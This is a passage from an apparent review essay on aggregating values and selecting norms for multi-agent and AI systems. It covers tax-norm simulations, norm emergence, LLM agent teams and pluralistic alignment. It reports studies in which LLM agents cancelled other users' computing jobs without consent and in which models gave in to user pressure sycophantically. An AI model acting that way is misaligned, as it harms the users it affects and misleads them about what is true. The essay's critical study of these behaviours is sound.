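$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[A(S_\pi \cup \{i\}) - A(S_\pi)\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all the orders in which the norms could come into force, $S_\pi$ contains the norms that come before $i$, and $A$ is the score.

To remove a norm, Montes and Sierra reset its parameters to a baseline: no tax, no chance of catching evaders, no fine, and equal shares of the fund for every group. With all four norms at the baseline, nobody's wealth changes. The Shapley values should therefore add up to the improvement over having no norms.

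| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Total | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |

Montes and Sierra conclude from the first column that collecting tax is what narrows the gaps in wealth. The baseline makes this conclusion misleading. "Removing" redistribution leaves equal shares in place, and the shares in the equality norms are already close to equal, so redistribution appears to have almost no effect. If we apply the equality norms once to the groups' average starting wealth (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90), collecting the tax lowers the Gini index only from 0.320 to 0.315. Paying the money back then lowers it to about 0.21.

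The zero for tax rates in the last column is doubtful too. The paper says the column's total matches the improvement over having no norms, but the total is 0.83 and the improvement is 0.88. Even a true zero wouldn't show that tax rates have no effect, because a norm can help in some combinations of norms and do harm in others.

### Whether one set of norms can serve two values

Montes and Sierra call values compatible to degree $d$ under a norm system if the system scores at least $d$ on each of them. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree 0.60 under the fairness norms, but only −0.28 under the equality norms.

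These figures describe only two norm systems, though, and don't show how far the values themselves conflict. The search for equality ignored fairness, so another system might do as well on equality and much better on fairness. The search for a compromise addresses this by maximising the lower of the two scores, and it reached 0.74 on both. That isn't necessarily the best choice, because the product norms score 0.03 lower on equality but 0.14 higher on fairness, a trade many people would accept.

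The product is a poor target for a search. The equality norms score better than no norms on both values, yet the product is lower with them (−0.26) than without them (−0.22). Whenever fairness is negative and equality is positive, more equality lowers the product.

### Evolving norms for several values at once

Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, evolve a population of norm settings without combining the values into one score. They keep each setting unless another does at least as well on every value and better on at least one, then let the agents vote on which of the remaining settings to adopt.

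They used the same tax model, first with two values, equality and fairness, and then with five. In the second version, the government values equality. The poorest group wants a low tax rate for itself, the second-poorest has no value of its own, the middle group values fairness, the second-richest wants to gain as much as possible from the fund, and the richest wants the largest possible share of all wealth.

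Riad and colleagues ran four evolutionary algorithms 30 times each, for 500 generations per run. They compared the algorithms by hypervolume, where higher is better. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores an algorithm's solutions dominate.

| Algorithm | Average with two values | Average with five values |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.322 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.343 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.386 |
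| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 0.378 |

With two values, the first three algorithms were statistically tied. With five, MOEA/DD and MOMBI2 tied for first, although MOEA/DD came closer to the best known set of solutions. The algorithm that did best with two values did worst with five, so a designer should try more than one.

The vote is the weakest part of the method. Each agent picks a norm at random and votes for the setting that gives that norm the highest number. For taxes, the agent looks at its own group's rate, so if the rule is taken literally, a citizen who picks taxes votes to pay as much as possible. The agents' values play no part in the vote. In the winning setting for five values, the poorest group pays 71% in tax, although it wanted only a low tax rate. Agents could instead vote for the setting that scores best on their own value.

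For two values, the winning setting scored 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness, beating Montes and Sierra's compromise on both. But as published, that setting has a 92% chance of catching an evader, above the paper's limit of 50%, and its shares of the fund add up to 276%. In the winning setting for five values, the shares add up to 372% and the fourth group gains 1.05 times the whole fund. That gain would be impossible if the shares added up to 100%, so the program may have paid out money it never collected. The results therefore don't show that this method finds better norms.

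### When the stand-in is served and the value is not

The fairness score counts only evaders. But at most ten of the poorest group's 40 members are evaders, so at least 30 are always honest taxpayers. Under the fairness norms, this group gets 2% of the fund.

The equality score is also incomplete. The compromise norms score 0.74 even though they divide the society into two classes, one with more than 50 units of wealth and one with less. A more extreme policy, which few people who value equality would want to live under, would score even higher. If the government took everything from everyone in every round, caught half the evaders, and paid out equal shares, the equality score would be about 0.91 by a rough calculation, which is high enough to end the search.

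Designers can check for such problems by scoring the selected norms on measures the search did not use, such as the wealth of the poorest honest taxpayer.

Taking everything also does no economic damage in this model, because the agents never change their behaviour. Nobody works less or leaves, and the fund earns 5% however much the government takes, so higher taxes make the society richer. Evaders evade whatever the risk, so a fine can make them poorer but can't deter them, and deterrence is the main purpose of many real fines. Montes and Sierra left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how agents reason.

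### Language models as the simulated society

Language models can play citizens who respond to the norms. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers who chose their hours while another model, the planner, adjusted the tax rates. Its welfare measure gave more weight to people with low incomes. Welfare reached 90% of the benchmark when the planner changed the rates every 128 steps, but only 62% when it changed them every 8 steps, because the workers needed time to adapt. In the main test, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% over current US rates, while a search over a grid of rates raised it by 114%. *TaxAgent* (2025), another tax-setting system, also increased equality in simulation without much loss of productivity.

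Part of the welfare in that main test depended on opinions the researchers gave the simulated workers. They described one worker as an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. Workers who were dissatisfied with their taxes lost utility, so a planner could raise welfare by setting taxes to suit the descriptions, whether or not real entrepreneurs feel that way.

Language models can also follow norms written in ordinary words. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved rules for six agents who gather materials for two building projects. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent who has contributed least. The score is

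$$0.5 \times \text{productivity} + 0.3 \times \text{survival} - 0.2 \times \text{conflict}$$

with a minimum of 0. The evolved rules scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for rules telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 0.332 for rules written by the language model Claude 4.5 Opus. The best rules told agents to deposit materials immediately and broadcast messages only in particular cases. Communication fell from 62% of actions under the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules to 0.9%.

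Kumar and colleagues included survival to protect the worst-off, but the overseer eliminates four of the six agents whatever the rules are. Survival was therefore the same under all three sets of rules, and the differences between them came almost entirely from productivity. Language models are also expensive to run, and the search tested each set of rules only twice, compared with 500 simulations per setting in the tax model.

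Evolved rules can do worse than no rules when incentives change. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) used a game in which players put tokens into a pool that grows by half before they split it. Evolution produced rules to contribute everything and punish anyone who didn't, which scored 0.470, compared with 0.332 for no rules. When the pool shrank by a quarter instead, the same rules scored 0.477, but no rules scored 0.513, because every contribution destroyed value. A designer would have to repeat the search whenever the incentives changed.

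It is also unclear how closely language models behave like the people they represent. *Law in Silico* (2025) simulated a society with changeable laws and got crime rates close to real ones. But *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that models can match a group's overall behaviour without matching individual decisions. This is a serious problem for choosing norms, because a norm works by changing those decisions. Results also depend on details of the set-up. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing the rules of interaction altered the outcome even when the agents and payoffs stayed the same.

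*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) accepts such simulations for exploring hypotheses if the results are consistent across repeated runs, reworded prompts and different models. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) warns against relying on technical rigour to stop harmful results from reaching policymakers. A council could reasonably use a simulation to pick two parking fines to try on a few streets, then choose between them by watching what drivers do.

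## Choosing norms from above or letting them emerge among agents

A council that sets a parking fine chooses a norm from above, but many norms develop without any authority setting them, which is called norm emergence. For example, people queue at bus stops without being told to, and software agents that interact often enough can settle on shared rules. A designer who has selected a norm system still has to decide how much of it to enact and how much to leave to the agents.

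### How norms emerge

Norms can emerge as agents interact repeatedly. Each agent tries an action, sees the result and what others do, and then repeats what worked or copies agents who did well. Sanctions, such as a rebuke or a refusal to cooperate, make some actions less rewarding. Once most agents behave alike, anyone who behaves differently tends to do worse, so the pattern lasts. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) follows a common convention and counts a norm as having emerged when 90% of agents have adopted the same behaviour.

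Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, observed conventions emerging in groups of 24 language-model agents. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five games and didn't know they belonged to a group. Every group still converged on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

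Some letters won far more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. With the letters Q and M, new agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third game they chose it 56.3% of the time, because their reaction to failure depended on the order in which they had played the letters. Agents that failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45%. Testing the agents one at a time, before they had any history, would not have revealed this bias.

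Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always played the letter the group had not adopted. The share of these agents needed to overturn the group's convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Similar experiments with people suggest about 25%.

No letter is better than another, so these experiments are about coordination and can't show whether agents would settle on a fair norm. They do show that a norm's popularity is weak evidence that the agents wanted it.

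Agents can also behave alike without influencing one another. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) attributes such behaviour to the agents' shared model, which gives them similar decision rules, so a traffic forecast can push many of them the same way at once. A designer who sees 90% of agents doing the same thing should therefore check whether each would do it alone. If they would, changing the model may work better than changing the incentives.

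### Why a bad norm can last

*Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) discusses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get a total of 2 instead of the 6 they would get by cooperating. Neither can do better by changing alone.

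A sanction can fix this if it takes more than 2 points from defectors, because cooperating then becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. But the same penalty on cooperators would give both players even more reason to defect. Sanctions stabilise whichever norm the agents enforce, so a designer who wants good norms to emerge has to bring in values some other way.

### Rewarding agents for fairness

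Woodgate and colleagues built a value into agents' rewards. In one of their two simulations, four agents each have a garden plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. Agents can eat berries or throw them to a neighbour. An agent's reward rises by 0.4 if it improves the well-being of the worst-off agent, and falls by 0.4 if it could have done so and didn't. This rule applies Rawls's maximin principle. A comparison society has no such bonus or penalty, but both societies reward agents for throwing berries.

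| Average result | Comparison society | Maximin society |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being of any agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |

The differences in well-being are statistically significant, but the differences in berries eaten may be due to chance. The maximin agents developed sharing norms more often, such as throwing a berry when they were healthy, had berries and saw a neighbour doing badly.

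The maximin agents were rewarded for helping the worst-off agent, so it isn't surprising that they did. The setting was also favourable, because every agent could see everyone's well-being and no maximin agent had to deal with selfish ones. The published settings can't all be right. Agents start with 5 units of health and lose 0.01 per step, so none could die within the 50-step limit, yet in some episodes all the agents died, which brought the average length below 50 steps.

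The experiment also mixes the two routes, since the sharing norms emerged among the agents but the researchers chose maximin. They argue that agents who learn only from existing behaviour will copy its injustices, and that a principle from ethics avoids this. That is a good reason to use some principle, but it doesn't determine which one a designer should choose. In a follow-up, *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (2025), Woodgate and Ajmeri combine several principles because any single one can give unintuitive answers, and note that the principles may conflict.

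### Weighing the values of everyone affected

Agents can also use the values of the people they serve. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Elessar*, designed agents for a phone app that shares the user's location. In their example, Frank visits Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank has promised to tell his mother, Grace, where he is, and he enjoys posting publicly, but Harold has forbidden him to reveal Harold's location publicly.

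For each option, the agent calculates how far each person falls short of the best available result on each value, multiplied by the weight that person gives the value. It then looks at the total loss and at the largest single loss:

| Share with | Frank's loss | Harold's loss | Total | Largest loss on one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
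| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The agent rescales the last two columns to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. Sharing only with Grace has the lowest average, 0.17, so the agent chooses it.

Ajmeri and Guo's team describe the largest-loss measure as protecting the worst-off individual, but it considers only one value at a time. Frank's losses under the winning option are spread over three values and add up to 5, more than Harold would lose under either alternative. If the agent compared each person's total loss, sharing with everyone would be best on both measures, and the app would publish Harold's location against his wishes. Considering one value at a time is cruder but gives the better answer here, partly because the calculation doesn't treat Harold's prohibition as a reason in itself.

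The experiment used survey answers from 58 students to set the preferences of 580 simulated users. The worst-off user's utility from each decision averaged −0.57 with Elessar, −1.14 if agents considered only their owner, and −1.15 if they followed the majority. It was lowest, at −1.55, if agents always chose the most private option, presumably because some users had good reasons to share. Elessar also produced the highest average utility in the mixed society, though majority voting did slightly better among users who cared little about privacy.

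Elessar's agents choose actions under existing norms, and Ajmeri and Guo's team leave open how norms would emerge among the agents. But unlike the letter game, the experiment deals with real differences in values.

### Breaking a norm for a reason

Elessar's agents may break a norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that agents need this freedom, because a system that makes forbidden actions impossible can't cope with situations its designer didn't foresee. They want agents to reason about the values behind a norm and to choose whether and how to break it.

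Suppose a delivery robot that must stay on the pavement sees a child fall in the road. Keeping to the pavement serves order, and going to help serves safety. In Bench-Capon and Modgil's approach, an objection defeats an argument only if the objection's value ranks at least as high as the argument's. If safety ranks above order, the objection that robots belong on the pavement fails, so the robot goes to help and can explain why afterwards.

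Other agents can then distinguish a justified exception from a selfish breach, and sanction only the second. But the method needs an acceptable ranking of the values. People who disagree about the ranking will also disagree about which breaches were justified, so their values still have to be combined.

### Negotiating norms

Negotiation lies between choosing norms from above and letting them emerge. In *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021), the parties exchange offers, each consisting of one or more norms. A party can reply by changing whom a norm covers, under what condition it applies, what action it governs, or whether it permits or prohibits that action.

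In their example, a government agency asks for access to patient records, and a hospital replies with a prohibition. The agency then asks for access only in national security cases, and the hospital counters by allowing one officer access in those cases. Nobody proposed this at the start, so a list of candidate norms might well have missed it.

The hospital's software scores each change by adding the weights of the values it helps and subtracting the weights of those it harms. If privacy has a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3, restricting access from the whole agency to one officer scores 0.4. The score doesn't measure how much a change helps, and it depends on how finely the roles are divided. If the roles also include departments, the software can restrict access in two steps, from agency to department and then to officer, each scoring 0.4, so the same final norm scores 0.8.

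Aydoğan and colleagues had 16 computer science students negotiate for the agency against both this software and a simpler version. Seven students were told to get unrestricted access, and nine could accept access for one officer in security cases.

| | Unrestricted access: Nova | Unrestricted access: simpler version | Limited access: Nova | Limited access: simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the two sides (0–1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
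| Students' rating of the agreement (0–10) | 6.43 | 3.71 | 7.78 | 4.56 |

Only the second group's difference in ratings was statistically significant. With so few students, the study shows that people can use the system and mostly prefer it to a cruder one, but not that negotiated norms are better than selected ones. The patients whose records were at stake took no part in the negotiations, and an agreement that suits both negotiators can still be bad for the patients.

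### Teams of language-model agents

Recent experiments with language-model agents test what happens when nobody is clearly in charge of a shared goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. A single agent had to choose a compromise, as did a team in which one agent managed eight others, all running the same model.

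With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor guide to its results on the other.

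Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the models. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's code, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager gave to everyone.

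The main cause on the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice the harm and try to fix it, and these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The safety specification barely changed those behaviours, and seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the job.

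Telling every agent to take responsibility for safety didn't reliably close the gap, while giving the duty to one named agent often did. This matters for selecting norms because the formula that scores them from judgements of actions can't distinguish these two obligations, which require the same action.

Patient safety and cost are values, so these results concern more than coordination. But the teams were judged against a single agent's behavior, and nobody showed that the single agent's compromise between safety and cost was right. Software that treated every patient would have had a perfect safety score. The teams also worked on one task at a time, so the experiment tested ways of assigning responsibility and gave norms little time to emerge.

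In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve. In one test, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all the researchers' jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for one agent serving everyone. Larger teams were more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16.

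Rules from above helped, but the kind that worked best depended on the setting. In a simulated clinic, agents for urgent patients had to find appointments in a full calendar. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% for a single agent serving everyone. In group food orders and travel bookings, written rules against overriding other users helped less. Blocking agents from checking out until they had read their messages worked better. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with this block, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without it. The block is the kind of hard-wired rule that Bench-Capon and Modgil warn about, though it only delays an action rather than forbidding it.

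Most of these tests measure coordination, since the researchers had already decided what each job or booking was worth. The exception is consent, which came up in the computing test when agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A designer who looked only at output would therefore want to encourage the practice, though users whose jobs were cancelled might object.

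### Comparing the routes

| | Select norms | Negotiate norms | Let norms emerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Candidate norms, people's values, and a score for each norm | Each party's own values | Little in advance, but much more to predict the result |
| Source of legitimacy | The authority, and the people whose values it used | Agreement between the parties | Acceptance, which may be forced |
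| Compliance | Often needs enforcement | Likely among those who agreed | High from the start, by definition |
| Adapting to change | Someone must revise the norms | The parties must meet again | Quick if agents gain by changing alone, otherwise slow |
| Likely cause of a bad norm | A poor list or the wrong values | The people who pay for it are absent | Agents settle on it early and can't leave it alone |

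Emergence seems strongest on compliance, but Ajmeri and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on keeping values and norms in balance that compliance rates don't show whether people have accepted a norm or fear the penalty. Emergence is also less adaptable than it sounds, because a group can keep an outdated norm when everyone would have to switch at once. An authority can sometimes solve that problem with an announcement.

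Choosing norms requires the power to enact them, and Serramia and colleagues write for a policy maker or system designer who has that power. Where norms emerge among agents instead, the designer can still use the scores from their method to evaluate those norms. If agents in the litter game settle on kicking litter aside, the designer can see that the duty to bin litter in one's way scores higher, and can consider whether changing the agents' habits is worth the trouble.

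An audit first has to infer a norm from behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit more than one norm. If most agents throw berries to a hungry neighbour, they may regard sharing as a duty or just as something they are free to do. How they treat an agent that doesn't share is better evidence of which it is than how often they share.

### Combining them

A designer can enact a small core of norms and let the rest emerge. The core should include norms that protect people from serious harm and norms that protect people who take no part in the agents' interactions, such as the patients in the hospital example. Agents can settle matters where any shared answer will do, such as which side of a corridor to use. If agents already follow some norms that the designer can't change, the selection program can treat those as fixed and search for the best additions that don't conflict with them.

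The core will also need revising, and Ajmeri and colleagues suggest using breaches as evidence of when to change it. A single breach may mean nothing, but repeated breaches, especially when people give reasons for them, suggest that a norm no longer fits their values. Examples include a strict mask rule that most passengers ignore and a vaccination requirement that stays in force after the pandemic ends. The organisation would then draw up possible changes, let the people affected deliberate, and enact the result. People may also revise their own values after living with a norm.

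Ajmeri and colleagues present this as a research agenda and don't test it. One open problem is how quickly to revise norms. People lose trust in norms that change too slowly, but they can't coordinate if norms change too quickly. In a tax simulation by Karten and colleagues, for example, welfare suffered when the rates changed too often. A designer should give agents time to adapt to a new norm before treating their breaches as evidence against it, unless the norm is doing serious harm.

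## What these methods offer AI that must serve people who disagree

A chatbot's users disagree about religion, politics and manners, and its developer has to decide how the chatbot should handle that. Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment think a model should reflect such disagreement instead of averaging it away. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) explains the three main forms of pluralistic alignment using the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want many more, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

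- Overton pluralism means presenting the range of views that people hold. The model would describe all three.
- Steerable pluralism means following a chosen view. If a user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, its answer should do so.
- Distributional pluralism means matching the population's spread of views. Over many runs, the model would give the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

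A model can match a population overall and still be wrong about every group in it. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size support a policy, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Only 29 of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed specified both a form of pluralism and a real population to compare the model with. Many researchers measure how far models are from people's values, but *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few try to train a model to match the distribution of those values.

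Norm selection and value aggregation produce one set of rules or one value system, along with the scores behind it. A single result is more useful than a range of views when an AI system has to act. A model can describe three views on whether to allow cars on a street, but an agent controlling the barrier must let a car through or stop it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) lists a model's constitution and a shared safety policy among the decisions that require people to converge. A developer could use aggregation to make these decisions, and let the model present or adopt different views within the resulting rules. Aggregation can also produce separate value systems for different groups, which *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* says existing work on pluralistic alignment has no way to compute.

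### What they add to training on pooled preferences

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. When people disagree, the reward model blends their choices. According to research cited in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), this blending amounts to a Borda rule, a voting method that gives options points for their place in each person's ranking. Developers who use RLHF are therefore already combining people's preferences by a particular rule, even if they never chose one.

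Naming values separately from actions records the reason for a choice, which a comparison between options leaves out. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that putting a career before relationships looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. There is some evidence that named values also improve prediction. In *VALUEFLOW*, steering the language model Phi-4 with value profiles raised its accuracy in predicting survey answers from 44.5% to 57.4% for groups defined by religion. But in the Swiss train study, a plain preference model predicted travellers' choices better than one built from named values.

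The evidence for separating meaning from priority comes from simulations. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, agents answered separate questions about what each value meant and what they preferred overall. The new method, which gives precedence to meanings, got 97% of comparisons about professionalism right, while an existing method got 86%. But all the agents shared the same meanings, so the result doesn't show that the method helps when people mean different things by the same word.

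Choosing the fairness rule openly has the least experimental support. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) argues that transparent aggregation lets people see how much their values count, but offers no experiment. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested the related choice of whose preferences to include. They used a lottery to choose a group of 145 people that matched the US population on seven characteristics, such as age and religion, and trained Llama models on their preferences. They then judged the models against 75 principles from a representative US panel.

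The models trained on the 145 people came first under all six methods of combining the results, ahead of models trained on everyone's preferences. Models trained on everyone, but with each person weighted by their chance of selection, also beat the unweighted version. So representation made a difference even with much less data. But the six methods only ranked the finished models, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer trains with a different fairness rule.

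### The closest current methods

| Method | What people supply | Who or what settles conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Value aggregation and norm selection | Value systems | A formula chosen in advance |
| Multi-objective reinforcement learning | Feedback on each value, or on what each person wants | A formula, or whoever chooses between the learned policies |
| Steerable models | A target for each attribute | Each user |
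| Publicly sourced constitutions | Principles, or rankings of answers | The developer or a deliberative body |

**Multi-objective reinforcement learning.** Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program on a single reward. The multi-objective version keeps a separate reward for each value, and can learn a set of policies that each suit a different trade-off. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it could serve many people at once. Each person has a utility function $u_i$ that turns the rewards for all the values, $\mathbf{v}$, into one number. A welfare function then combines these numbers. One candidate is the generalised Gini function, which sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight:

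$$\text{welfare} = \sum_i w_i\, u_i^{\uparrow}(\mathbf{v}), \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$$

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that gives three people utilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.46, and one that gives everyone 0.5 scores 0.50. The second policy scores higher even though its total utility is lower.

This approach avoids two problems with minimising distance to a consensus. It compares how well each person does by their own values, instead of how far an official table is from theirs. It also can't overturn a unanimous preference, because a policy that everyone prefers has higher welfare. But the Gini function needs everyone's utilities to be on a common scale.

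In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no agent that combined several values with several people's priorities in this way. Most algorithms worked efficiently with only two to four objectives, while Schwartz's basic list would need ten. The 2026 simulations with separate policies for each group are a step towards such an agent, but they used only two or three values and did not settle which group's policy to follow when only one can be followed.

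**Steerable models.** In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a language model a few examples, then have it compare possible responses on a set of attributes and choose one that suits the user. Their method beat several others on two benchmarks, one about moral decisions and one about the qualities of helpful answers. It works well for personal matters, but if two residents steer the city's barrier in opposite directions, someone still has to decide which direction it follows.

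Checking only a model's answers may also fail to show that it applies the wrong values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one of the areas it tested, models were similarly accurate but differed widely in how closely they followed an organisation's own way of deciding.

**Publicly sourced constitutions.** In Constitutional AI, a model learns to criticise and revise its answers using a written list of principles. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 people to suggest principles and condensed the suggestions into a list of 75, which Sana and colleagues later used. About half of the list overlapped with the company's own constitution. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model trained on the public list did as well on performance benchmarks and was less biased, but the process let principles chosen by most participants govern everyone.

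OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started with answers instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt in a set, and a model ranked the same answers by OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Like the coherence measure, this average could hide a group that disagrees with the document most of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes proposed through this process, but didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

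### Objections to aggregation

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that aggregation isn't enough, because a model can reflect a whole population's views and still tell each user what they want to hear. They wrote conversations in which a user makes a claim and then insists on it without giving a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. When the models changed position, human coders found a principled reason for the change only 18% of the time for Claude and 11% for GPT-4o.

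This is good evidence that those two models, both since superseded, gave in to pressure. It is weaker evidence about aggregation, because the test didn't compare ways of combining people's values. A third of the claims were broadly correct, so moving towards the user wasn't always a mistake. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that aggregation is still necessary. They also ask whose idea of a "principled" change should count, and any answer that includes more than one person's idea requires a way to combine those ideas.

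A system can combine people's values and still show where they disagree. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision of an AI constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version of equal standing. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. A model could then present all versions, use a minority version where it applies, or refer the decision to a person. A consensus value system could similarly publish the main clusters of opinion beside each number.

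Beltoft and colleagues tested their process only in a simulation of people acting in bad faith. The constitution stayed stable when half the citizens were malicious, as long as well-intentioned people held three-quarters of the seats on the deliberating committee. The researchers didn't test whether people would accept the constitution or how a model trained on it would behave.

LaCroix (2026) raises an objection that is harder to answer in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. An AI system is always aligned with particular people, and it can serve its developer well while harming those it affects. Deciding whose interests count is therefore a question of governance that better engineering can't settle. Aggregation formulas can't settle it either, because they take the list of people and their weights as given. In OpenAI's survey, for example,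 the public gave its views, but the company chose the prompts and decided which changes to make.

An open formula at least lets outsiders see who was included and recalculate the result with other people or weights. LaCroix grants that aggregation can in principle preserve disagreement, but thinks the pressure to build consistent, usable products favours a single answer.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, question whether alignment is the right goal. They argue that societies hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts, not because their members share objectives, and that pursuing alignment may lead one group to impose its values on others. This is a good reason not to treat a consensus value system as what a society values. The objection applies less to norm selection, because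 people can accept the same speed limit without agreeing on why it is right.

Edelman and colleagues object to the way these methods describe values. A label with a number doesn't record why someone values honesty, for example because it makes trust possible. Written principles can be too vague. An instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether a model should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. Judgement functions are more definite because they would score that action directly, but without the reasons behind the score, a program can't work out what to do in a new case.

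Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would include such reasons and the connections between values. To get past political slogans, one early version interviews people about what they would pay attention to, such as kindness or compassion, when making a hard choice. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Situations nobody listed

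The Dutch and European tests of aggregation used at most five values and six listed options. People constantly ask a deployed model about situations that aren't on any list, so something has to supply the missing judgements.

A program could learn a function that scores new behaviour, but this can go wrong. In the Firefighters simulation, a method trained on a fixed set of comparisons predicted most of the agents' preferences but produced incompetent behaviour. Its largest loss of utility, compared with the best available behaviour, was 46.7. Another method, which kept collecting the agents' preferences about new behaviour as it learned, reduced this to 0.17. Predicting choices between listed options is therefore poor evidence that a program can act well on the same values. Asking more questions worked in a simulation with 400 situations and five actions, but people would tire of answering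 long before their answers covered everyday situations.

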